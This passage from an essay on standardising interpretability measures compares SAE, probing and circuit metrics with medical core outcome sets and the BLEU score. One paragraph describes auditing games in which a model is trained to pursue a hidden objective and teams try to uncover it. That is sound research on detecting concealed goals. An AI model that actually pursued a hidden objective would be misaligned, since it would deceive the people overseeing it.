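Any forecast of how interpretability researchers would respond to a core set is an inference from medicine. Time and expense should be less of an obstacle for quick automated measures such as those in SAEBench. If a researcher releases her model and SAE, others can also compute a missing score years later, whereas nobody can X-ray a patient's joints as they were during a past trial.

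Some automated measures still take much more compute than others. Measuring stability across five seeds requires training five SAEs instead of one, which could be expensive for a large model. Human studies are slower still, and would probably be the first outcome researchers left out, as radiographs were in arthritis trials. A core set could require human studies only from papers that claim their explanations help people, and the cheaper measures from all other papers.

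Experiments in interpretability take days or months instead of years, so a new set could appear in papers much sooner than the arthritis set did, but it would also become outdated sooner. Its developers would need to say from the start who can revise it and when, or they would face the trial investigator's question about rival groups.

No organisation in interpretability has the power of a drug regulator, which can keep a product off the market. Several could still make the set a condition of something that researchers want:

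- **Conferences** could add the core outcomes to their submission checklists. The British funder's experience suggests that reviewers would also have to ask for missing results. Conferences have no control over work that appears only as a preprint or on a company's website.
- **Benchmark maintainers** could list a method only if its authors submit every core score. MIB's organisers, for example, could insist on both CPR and CMD. Running one piece of software that produces all the scores would be as convenient as using the combined arthritis criteria. Maintainers might need to exempt the largest models, which some teams can't afford to run.
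- **Funders** could require the set in grant applications and check the final papers against it. This would reach academic researchers but have little effect on companies that pay for their own research.
- **AI developers** could require it for any interpretability result that they use as evidence that a model is safe. They have the models and the computing power, but also an interest in choosing undemanding measures.

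In arthritis research, companies used the core set more than other investigators did, probably because regulators expected them to. AI companies would have less reason to use one unless a regulator, customer or outside auditor asked for the results. It may be easiest to start with benchmark maintainers because they can enforce its use automatically, although they reach only researchers who want to appear in their rankings.

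Interpretability researchers could be more territorial than medical researchers because so many of them have designed their own measures. Involving them early might help. Everyone else would have an easy reason to ignore a set that came from one laboratory or covered only one kind of method.

Before launching a core set, its developers should count how many recent papers already report each outcome. A set for SAEs that listed only reconstruction and sparsity would probably have high uptake at launch, because researchers usually report both already. If the set also included stability or a null baseline, a rise in the share of papers reporting either one would be much better evidence that the set had changed what researchers do.

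## Whether interpretability measures capture what they name

Wide adoption of a core set would do little good if its measures did not capture the properties they are named after. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over trial investigators in checking this, because they can build a network that has learned nothing, or one whose workings they already know, and see whether a measure gives the score it should.

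### Good scores on random networks

Tests on random networks became well known in 2018 through work on saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image most affected a network's classification. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, and some saliency methods still produced convincing maps. Those maps largely traced the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

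Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They compared trained models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, with versions of the same models that had random weights. They also made a control that should have been impossible to interpret by replacing each word's input to the trained model with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

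They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts also activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

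Random networks can score well because they still give each word its own pattern of activity. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that responds only to one word, such as "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" predicts it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, but not whether the network learned anything interesting.

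Two earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Automated scores separated the two when the networks had only one layer, and SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that model size and the nature of language explain the discrepancy. They first released their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to one that identifies the metrics as the problem. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they accept that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE might describe correctly.

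*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. Each SAE feature has a direction, which is the pattern of activity it adds to the reconstruction. In the best-performing baseline, the directions started at random and had to stay close to where they started. This baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On two other SAEBench measures, sparse probing and RAVEL, it scored 0.69 against 0.72 and 0.73 against 0.72, respectively.

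These results are less damning than they look, because each "close" direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough to align it substantially with something the model represents. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, scores on two measures fell clearly: reconstruction to 0.58, against 0.85 for a fully trained SAE, and RAVEL to about 0.6, against 0.72 to 0.74.

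Sparse probing was a much worse measure. In one comparison, an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE. Guessing would score 0.50. The SAEs had more than 73,000 features, and the test picks whichever feature best separates the texts, so some random feature will usually do well. Chanin's audit found that a newer version of sparse probing gives very consistent scores, but scores can be consistent without reflecting what the SAE has learned.

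### The dead salmon test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested so many places that some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need better protection against similar errors. It proposes running the same method on $B$ randomised networks and counting the number $k$ that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is then

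$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match the real one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. A random copy still preserves information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are often enough to classify it. The test used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger test might have found it significant.

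Probes can also pass such tests, as in another experiment where they predicted the coordinates of places from activity in a small Pythia model. The model's representations of the place names explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates before any layer had processed them. Passing these representations through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than the random layers did. Part of the information therefore came from the names and part from what the layers had learned, which a comparison with guessing could not have shown.

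A core set that required a null baseline would have to specify which one. The geography experiment kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers, so it tested what the layers add, whereas randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed anything.

The compute needed also varies by method. Probes take little compute to retrain, but each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on a high-end graphics card. Repeating that on 20 random networks would occupy one card for ten days. For SAEs, a core set could include results from one or two random networks and the size of the difference, without requiring a significance test.

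### Contradictory explanations with perfect scores

A null baseline can't show whether an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations were unique in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

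Méloux and colleagues first removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the part of the network thought to hold a step and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different arrangements.

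The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. In one example from Méloux and colleagues, two interpretations differ only in whether the last neuron uses both inputs or ignores one, and the combination of inputs that would distinguish them never occurs. But other interpretations assign different operations to the same neurons, and an auditor who wanted to know how the network works would get different answers from them.

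When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Nobody can search a large language model this way, but Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

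Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because several circuits can be equally small. Suppose two parts of a network can each produce a behaviour alone. A circuit containing either part without the other will get a perfect faithfulness score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a case like this and finds that interventions on single components can distinguish explanations that faithfulness scores can't. If a researcher ablates either part and the behaviour survives, she learns that the network has a backup.

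Whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit a model depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict or change the model's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that lets her do it, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions. But a company that tells a regulator its model does not use an applicant's gender must rule out explanations in which the model does. For such claims, a core set could require authors to report which alternative explanations they tested and how well each scored.

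Two papers describe the same limit in more general terms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one way of matching a network's parts to the variables in an explanation can be valid. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), perfect agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

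### A test that almost any explanation can pass

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. It is also the basis of distributed alignment search (DAS), which did well in MIB and RAVEL. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model completes "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" by first working out whether the giver was named first or second, and then choosing the other person. She can test this as follows:

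1. She runs the model on the sentence about Anna and Tom, where the giver was named second.
2. She runs it on another sentence, where the giver was named first.
3. She copies the activity that supposedly records the giver's position from the second run into the first.
4. She checks whether the model now answers "Tom", as it should if it believes that Anna is the giver.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of sentence pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. The third step is difficult because a network rarely stores such information in a few separate neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the network's activity so that the variable occupies its own part. They make the swap in that part and then convert the activity back.

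Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild, mainly that no two inputs produce the same activity at any layer and that, for any output, each layer has some pattern of activity that produces it. A complicated enough map can then identify the inputs from the activity, work out the algorithm's answer, and produce activity that leads to that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

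Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They tested the algorithm for the Anna and Tom task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task, reached 100% interchange accuracy. In the largest model, a powerful map achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With a linear map, which can only rotate the activity, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

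The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In a simpler experiment, one algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map Sutter and colleagues tried. They think their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough for that case.

Restricting researchers to linear maps may not be enough to solve the problem, because linear maps have a problem of their own, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features*. The restriction does have some basis, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing such a variable non-linearly.

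In one thought experiment, a language model writes "the key is" but "the keys are", so some direction in its activity controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The model also has a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, but this neuron has no connections to later layers and so cannot affect the output. A linear map can still combine the neuron's direction with the direction that controls the verb into a single feature. When a researcher swaps this feature between "the man" and "the woman", she also pushes the verb from "is" to "are". The test then wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

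Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. This makes high DAS scores, including those in shared benchmarks, harder to interpret.

A random network would expose the problem with non-linear maps, but it might not expose a parasite feature, which exploits directions that exist in a trained model. It would be better to run the same search for a relationship known to be false, such as the one between gender and verb number. If the false explanation scores almost as well as the proposed one, the score is weak evidence for the proposed one. A core set that included interchange accuracy would need to specify the kind of map and require such a control.

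### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers have the strongest case for standardising a measure now when they can check it against a known answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does this with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 are active at a time. The researchers trained four sparse autoencoder designs on the data and counted how many of these features each one recovered.

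When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, all four designs had a reconstruction score of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design recovered only three of the 3,200. A paper that reported only reconstruction scores would have made these designs look similar. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real networks, but *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more realistic data with correlated features.

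*InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, does something similar for circuits. It contains small transformers trained so that a known circuit carries out the task and the other parts do not affect the output. Researchers can therefore check whether a method finds the right components, as well as whether its circuit reproduces the behaviour. Networks trained this way may be tidier than ordinary ones, so a good score is necessary but does not guarantee that a method will work on a large language model.

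Auditing games are closer to how people hope to use interpretability. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data, so the result does not show how much SAEs contributed. A game would measure a method better if some teams had it and otherwise similar teams did not. Games also take too many resources to require of every paper.

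### Agreement between training runs

Stability across random seeds is easier to validate than most other outcomes because it concerns only whether two runs agree, which researchers can measure without knowing the true features. The results depend heavily on the SAE and on how researchers compare runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two large SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. The same year, Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK SAEs, and argued that the field should prioritize consistency.

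A share of matching features and an average similarity cannot be compared directly, but Song and colleagues' result suggests that instability depends partly on design, which researchers could improve if they measured instability routinely.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* offers a possible reason for low agreement. It reports that SAE directions often stay near their random starting points while reconstruction improves quickly. If so, two SAEs with different starting points could learn different features and still reconstruct the activity equally well, a weakness that would show up in measures of stability but not in measures of reconstruction.

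### Success on practical tasks

Researchers can avoid some arguments about true features by measuring whether a method helps with a practical task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in 2025 that the technology company Rakuten was using probes on SAE features to detect personal information. The probes' usefulness for that purpose depends on how much personal information they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

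Tests of practical usefulness still need a baseline. The random SAEs that did well at sparse probing might also make useful classifiers, so a good result from a trained SAE would not show that its learned features were responsible. AxBench is informative partly because it compares SAEs with prompting and other simple methods.

The data researchers use to test a method also matters. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a feature that seemed to represent a chat model's refusal to answer. Researchers had identified it from conversations, and it did not generalise to ordinary web text, which a test on more conversations would not have shown.

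### Sorting the measures

The table sorts the main candidate measures by how well the evidence supports using each one for the domain in the second column. The grades are judgements based on the studies above and in earlier sections.

| Measure | Domain | Validity evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across seeds, with a fixed matching rule | Stability | Good | It measures agreement directly |
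| Difference from a named null baseline | Whether a result depends on training | Good | The random network has learned nothing |
| Recovery of known features or circuits | Accuracy of a method | Good for test networks | Real networks may be harder |
| Performance on a practical task, compared with simple methods | Usefulness | Good for the task tested | Results may not carry over to other data |
| Loss recovery and other reconstruction scores | Completeness | Partial | SAEs can reconstruct activity well and miss most known features |
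| Circuit faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency | Causal validity | Partial | Scores depend on the ablation, and rival circuits can all pass |
| Interchange accuracy with linear maps | Causal validity | Partial | Parasite features can pass |
| Probe accuracy | Whether a network has learned a property | Partial with a null baseline, little without | Random networks pass on information from the input |
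| Automated interpretability score | Whether features reflect learning | Little | Random networks can score as well as trained ones |
| Sparse probing score | Whether features reflect learning | Little | Random directions can score as well as learned ones |
| Interchange accuracy with unrestricted maps | Causal validity | Little | Almost any algorithm can pass |

Several of the low grades would improve if the measures had narrower names. The automated interpretability score is a reasonable measure of how well a short description predicts a feature's activity, and reconstruction scores measure reconstruction. A core set could include both, named for what they measure and each reported with a null baseline, and leave "interpretability" and "completeness" as domains that still lack a good instrument.

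## What happened when fields fixed imperfect measures

A field that lacks a good measure can still standardise a passable one and plan to replace it later. Funders of mental health research chose to do this in 2020. Machine translation researchers had already standardised the BLEU score by habit, and they kept using it long after they knew its faults.

### The mental health mandate

In July 2020 Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, and the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) announced that they would make funding for depression and anxiety research conditional on the use of four questionnaires:

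- the PHQ-9, nine questions about depression in adults
- the GAD-7, seven questions about anxiety in adults
- the RCADS, which covers both conditions in children and adolescents
- the WHODAS, which asks adults how well they function in daily life

Researchers had developed more than 280 scales for depression alone. Dalzell's *Common metrics for mental health?* quotes Miranda Wolpert of Wellcome, who argued that without common measures scientists cannot know whether they are "investigating the same or different things". In *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health*, Krause, Gosling and colleagues (2026) write that fewer than half of depression studies report outcomes that reviewers can combine.

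The funders' side never claimed that the four questionnaires were ideal. In *The challenge of ensuring affordability, sustainability, consistency, and adaptability*, Krause, Chung and colleagues (2021), a group that included Wolpert, call such measures "good enough". They describe the choice as a compromise to get common measurement started, and expect researchers to add other scales that would expose any weaknesses. Farber, Gage and colleagues (2023) describe how more funders and several journals have since joined the effort, and Wellcome's *Experts must work together to power mental health science* reports seven agreed measures so far.

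An earlier consensus group had also chosen the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, after examining 15 scales in detail. According to *Standardization of health outcomes assessment for depression and anxiety*, the group's reasons included good test results, many translations and acceptance among scientists. Acceptance is a sensible practical reason, but it favours scales that are already popular. The group also warned that the GAD-7 may miss the effect of treatment on some disorders. For example, someone who avoids anxiety by never leaving home might score low on it.

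### Patalay and Fried's objections

Patalay and Fried, in *Prescribing measures*, responded within months. They saw clear benefits in common measurement but made four objections to the mandate.

They argued that a questionnaire can work in one setting and fail in another. The PHQ-9, for example, is a short screening tool that was not designed to track patients through treatment. Researchers had also rarely used the four questionnaires in some of the settings the funders cared about. Of 81 studies of school programmes against depression and anxiety, none used the RCADS and only one used the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. The questionnaires were therefore largely untried in schools, though they might still work well there.

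Patalay and Fried also feared that research would narrow. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms, nearly the same ones as the American diagnostic manual (the DSM), while common depression scales together cover more than 50. It omits anger, which is common in depression and associated with worse outcomes. The funders let researchers add other scales, but large surveys often have no room for more questions.

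A third concern was that the mandate would create two classes of research. Reviewers might prefer studies with the required questionnaires to better studies without them. Long-running studies might switch questionnaires to qualify for funding, which would interrupt their records. Patalay and Fried expected other institutions to copy the rule and apply it less flexibly. Brain-CODE, a Canadian platform for brain research data, now requires the PHQ-9 whenever a study's protocol covers depression in adults or adolescents, though it may have chosen the questionnaire independently of the mandate.

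The most important objection to core outcome sets is that studies can agree because they share a flawed measure. Suppose a drug improves depressed people's sleep and appetite by 4 points in total but worsens their irritability by 4 points. The PHQ-9 asks about sleep and appetite but not irritability, so two trials that use it will both show a 4-point benefit. If one trial had used a scale that also covered irritability, it would have shown no benefit, and someone would probably have asked why the results differed.

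However, using different scales in different trials is a poor way to find such a flaw, because the trials also differ in their patients and by chance. Giving both scales to everyone in one trial would reveal the flaw directly. The objection therefore applies mainly to core sets that allow only one instrument per domain. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by requiring only mean ablation. Two teams might then both report 83% for the circuit in the earlier faithfulness example without discovering that it scores 50% under resample ablation.

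### Exceptions, a pilot and a late review

Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* requires researchers who collect data on depression or anxiety to use at least one of the four questionnaires, as relevant to their question. They can add as many others as they like, and the required one need not be their primary outcome. In exceptional cases, Wellcome may accept a shorter version, such as the two-question PHQ-2, or no common measure, if the researchers justify it.

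Wellcome also requires researchers to report the answers to individual questions as well as total scores. In the invented drug trial, these answers would show that all the improvement came from sleep and appetite, but they could not reveal the irritability because nobody asked about it.

Canada's federal health research funder, CIHR, chose a weaker rule. In the pilot described in *Common Measures in Mental Health Research*, it expects teams to use the measures but lets them opt out. A team's decision does not affect its eligibility or ratings, and reviewers do not discuss it. CIHR uses the pilot to learn where the measures are suitable. This is an easy way to find problems before making the measures compulsory, although voluntary advice has had a limited effect on how widely core sets are used in medicine.

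Patalay and Fried had asked funders to test the questionnaires across settings before requiring them. Wellcome eventually paid for a thorough review of the evidence on all four, but the work started more than five years after the mandate. The review began in December 2025 and will last two years, according to CRESS's *METHODS develops a living evidence synthesis platform*. One of its two leaders, Karolin Krause, has advised the common measures initiative since 2021, so the review is not fully independent of the people who promoted the measures. In *Data Management and Sharing for Applicants and Awardees*, NIMH accepts that it needs to revisit its recommendations periodically and says it is working with other funders on a process for doing so.

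There seems to be no study yet of whether the mandate has made results easier to combine or has narrowed what researchers investigate.

### How people understand the PHQ

The month the review began, *JAMA Psychiatry* published evidence of a basic problem with the PHQ, the depression questionnaire. Respondents rate how often symptoms have "bothered" them, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Someone who oversleeps every day and doesn't mind should therefore answer "not at all", but will answer "nearly every day" if they pay attention only to frequency.

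In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) presented this case to 503 American adults from the general population and 342 with medium to high depression. All had just completed a version of the PHQ-8, which leaves out one of the nine questions. The researchers also asked participants how they had interpreted the questions and how they would interpret them in future.

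| Response | General population | People with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the oversleeping case as the instructions intend | 54.7% | 15.5% |
| Answered the oversleeping case by frequency | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| Had based their own answers on how often symptoms bothered them, as intended | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Had based their own answers on frequency alone | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Had considered both | 31.2% | 41.2% |
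| Would answer as intended in future | 22.3% | 9.9% |

The study doesn't show that existing depression scores are wrong by any particular amount. In both samples, people who interpreted the instructions differently had similar total scores. Oversleeping without being bothered by it is also an unusual case, since most symptoms on the list bother the people who have them. Eiko Fried co-wrote both the study and the objections to the mandate, but the questions are simple enough for anyone to repeat.

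An experiment summarised by epocrates, a medical information service, gives stronger evidence that the interpretation affects scores. Interviewers gave people the PHQ-9 twice. The second time, they stressed the word "bothered" to one group and explained that only bothersome symptoms counted. That group's average score fell by 2.6 points on a scale of 0 to 27, while the other group's scores changed little. More than half of the people who heard the explanation moved into a lower severity category.

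A randomised trial can still be valid despite this confusion, because both groups are equally likely to misread the questions. But if a therapy teaches people to worry less about poor sleep without improving their sleep, it will lower the scores only of those who answer according to how much their symptoms bother them. Its measured benefit will then depend on how participants read the questionnaire.

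Correcting the wording now could lead anyone who compared an old study with a new one to mistake a 2.6-point difference caused by the wording for an effect of treatment. The number of comparisons disrupted by a correction grows with the number of studies that use the questionnaire.

### How BLEU became the default

Machine translation researchers never voted for BLEU. Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 as a fast way to estimate translation quality. It compares a system's translation with a human one, called the reference, and counts the sequences of one to four words that they share:

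$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the system's translation that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday". The output "The committee accepted the proposal on Friday" scores 49, although it reverses the meaning. The output "The committee turned down the plan on Friday" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

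Researchers pool BLEU's counts over many sentences, so errors on individual sentences partly cancel out. BLEU was useful in practice. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) credits it and larger human evaluations with guiding a decade and a half of improvement in machine translation.

Post complained that researchers used the name "BLEU" for several different calculations. They split text into words in different ways, and some ignored capitalization. When he scored one system's output under common settings, the scores typically differed by about one point and in one case by 1.8, which is more than many papers report as an improvement. Adding a second reference translation raised another score from 22.0 to 25.3. He also could not establish the exact settings used in four of the seven influential papers he checked.

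To fix this, Post released SacreBLEU, a program that prepares the reference text itself and prints a line listing the settings and software version. He pointed to parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, where researchers had agreed on one scoring program and its settings and had compared results safely for almost thirty years.

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, that share was 82.1%. During the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better, but 89% of these were never used in the surveyed conferences outside the papers that introduced them.

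The choice of metric could change which system won. In the Japanese-to-English part of a 2020 competition, one system led by 1.1 BLEU points. Human judges preferred another system, which also scored higher on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of letters.

Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using BLEU so they could compare their results with earlier work, and because they thought they knew what a difference of one point meant. But many of these comparisons were unreliable. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from other papers, and many did not use SacreBLEU. Changing only how the text was prepared raised one system's score from 25.5 to 27.8. Some reviewers also insisted on BLEU, and one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a different metric without it.

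### What machine translation uses now

BLEU is no longer the near-universal main measure it was until recently, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). Many researchers now prefer learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. They still report BLEU, partly so that new results can be compared with two decades of old ones.

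The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) probably did much to bring about this change. It runs a competition in which researchers submit metrics and the organisers check them against human judgements. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites its results from as far back as 2013. The organisers included the words "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their 2022 report, which is listed in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026). Developers still enter new metrics, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's entries for 2025.

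Better translation systems may also have made BLEU less useful. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) reports how well automatic scores correlate with human scores for whole systems. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.94 on 2021 data to 0.54 on 2022 data, while COMET's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. Two years of data can't establish a trend, but BLEU's high correlation in the first year did not guarantee a high one in the second.

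Researchers had published criticism of BLEU by 2006 and had plenty of alternatives by 2020, but neither was enough to make the field move away from it. The later move coincided with the arrival of a much stronger replacement and repeated public tests in which BLEU did badly, though none of this proves what caused it.

Learned metrics can overrate systems that produce several candidate translations and use a similar metric to choose between them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn of this bias in their automatic rankings. WMT therefore treats those rankings as provisional and bases the official ones on human evaluation.

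### Why a fixed measure is hard to replace

Researchers who abandon a common measure on their own put themselves at a disadvantage. A translation researcher who dropped BLEU in 2019 could no longer compare results with earlier papers and risked a hostile review. Even if everyone preferred a better metric, they might all have waited for others to move first. A mental health researcher who needs Wellcome's money has even less freedom to drop a common measure.

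Researchers can also replace a measure much more easily when they have something independent to test it against. Researchers could show that COMET matched human judgements better than BLEU did. Depression researchers have no biological test or perfect questionnaire that could settle whether a new scale is better than the PHQ-9. Interpretability is somewhere between these cases, because researchers know the right answer only for artificial networks.

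Replacing a measure also takes money and time. Krause and colleagues warned in 2021 that success could overwhelm the developers of free questionnaires, because more users would need help after the original research grant had run out. The maintainers of an interpretability benchmark could have the same problem. If nobody pays them to repair a faulty metric or add new models, the benchmark will stay as it is while the field changes.

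Copyright can also keep some questionnaires from changing, because their owners can forbid it. But it can't explain why the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 have become fixed, since anyone may alter them freely. Making the software open would not keep an interpretability core set from becoming fixed either.

### Ways to keep a core set open to change

Version numbers let readers check whether two scores come from the same calculation. SacreBLEU prints a line that makes this check possible with almost no extra work, and an interpretability program could similarly record the ablation method, the prompts and the software version. But a version number doesn't show whether the measure is valid, and Marie and colleagues found that researchers were slow to adopt SacreBLEU.

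**Review dates** help if someone is responsible for the review. WMT tests metrics on a regular schedule. The International Consortium for Health Outcomes Measurement, which develops core sets, assigns steering groups to periodically examine new evidence and decide whether to revise its recommendations. NIMH's experience suggests that a general intention to revisit the list is much less effective.

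**Using several instruments for one domain** reduces the risk that everyone misses the same things. Patalay and Fried recommended a wider list of approved questionnaires, each tested for particular groups and purposes. Dalzell describes a similar approach in England's health service, where a national measure counts how many children improve on any one of several validated questionnaires.

To prevent selective reporting, investigators would need to name their instrument in advance or report results from more than one. Using two is a burden when patients must answer extra questions, but it takes little extra work when a program can compute both scores from the same experiment.

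A field that **agrees on domains before instruments** can replace an instrument without reopening the whole set. If interpretability researchers agreed to measure stability, they could later adopt a better rule for matching features and keep the domain. The mental health funders instead began with named questionnaires, so critics of the PHQ-9 had to challenge the mandate itself.

**Links between old and new scores** make a replacement less disruptive. Krause and colleagues describe how statisticians can place questions from different questionnaires on one underlying scale, then publish a table that converts a score on the old questionnaire into its nearest equivalent on the new one. Interpretability researchers can often do something simpler and run the new metric on models and SAEs that earlier teams released. Marie and colleagues did this for translation when they rescored systems from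 the 2020 competition.

Fields can also **revise a core outcome set**, as rheumatologists did for psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease linked to the skin condition psoriasis. The rheumatology network OMERACT endorsed six core outcomes in 2006 and left fatigue optional. In 2016 it endorsed a new version, developed with patients, that made fatigue a core outcome, as Ana-Maria Orbai and colleagues reported in 2017.

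Ten years would be far too long for interpretability, but the revision went better than the attempt to add fatigue to the rheumatoid arthritis set. Adding an outcome is easier than replacing an instrument, because results on the old outcomes remain comparable.

### Whether it is too early for standards

Some interpretability researchers may feel that their field is too young to standardise anything. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to begin a process, without imposing a finished framework. Early drafts would be imperfect, but they would show where researchers disagree and record the arguments. If the field waits, they say, its research may become too large and varied to organise later.

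Both cases support this warning about delay. In machine translation, BLEU became the de facto standard through reviewers and habit, without a vote or a date for reconsidering it. Mental health researchers produced hundreds of depression scales, and funders then had to choose among them after decades of incompatible results. Interpretability already shows both tendencies, since circuit researchers calculate faithfulness in many ways while SAE researchers routinely report reconstruction and sparsity.

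The same cases give less support to the idea that early standards will be easy to refine. Wellcome and NIMH also intended to review their choice. Patalay and Fried welcomed that plan but still feared that the mandate would spread so quickly that it would be hard to reverse. They gave the DSM as an example of a standard that persisted despite good intentions to keep revising it. By their reckoning, the full review of the questionnaires began five years late, because they had wanted the evidence before the mandate. Lan and colleagues propose continuous revision but set no deadline for defending or dropping old guidelines.

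They also answer the related objection that interpretability methods change too fast to standardise. They argue that particular techniques may disappear, but general approaches such as activation patching and steering will last, just as good programming habits have outlived many software tools. Machine translation partly supports this. Researchers still ask whether people judge a translation to be good, although the systems and metrics have changed almost completely since 2002.

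The details that make scores comparable are also the most likely to become outdated. A guideline to test claims about circuits by intervention could last for many years. But it would let researchers choose the kind of ablation, so their scores could still differ. A core set that specified one kind would need revision as soon as researchers found a better one.

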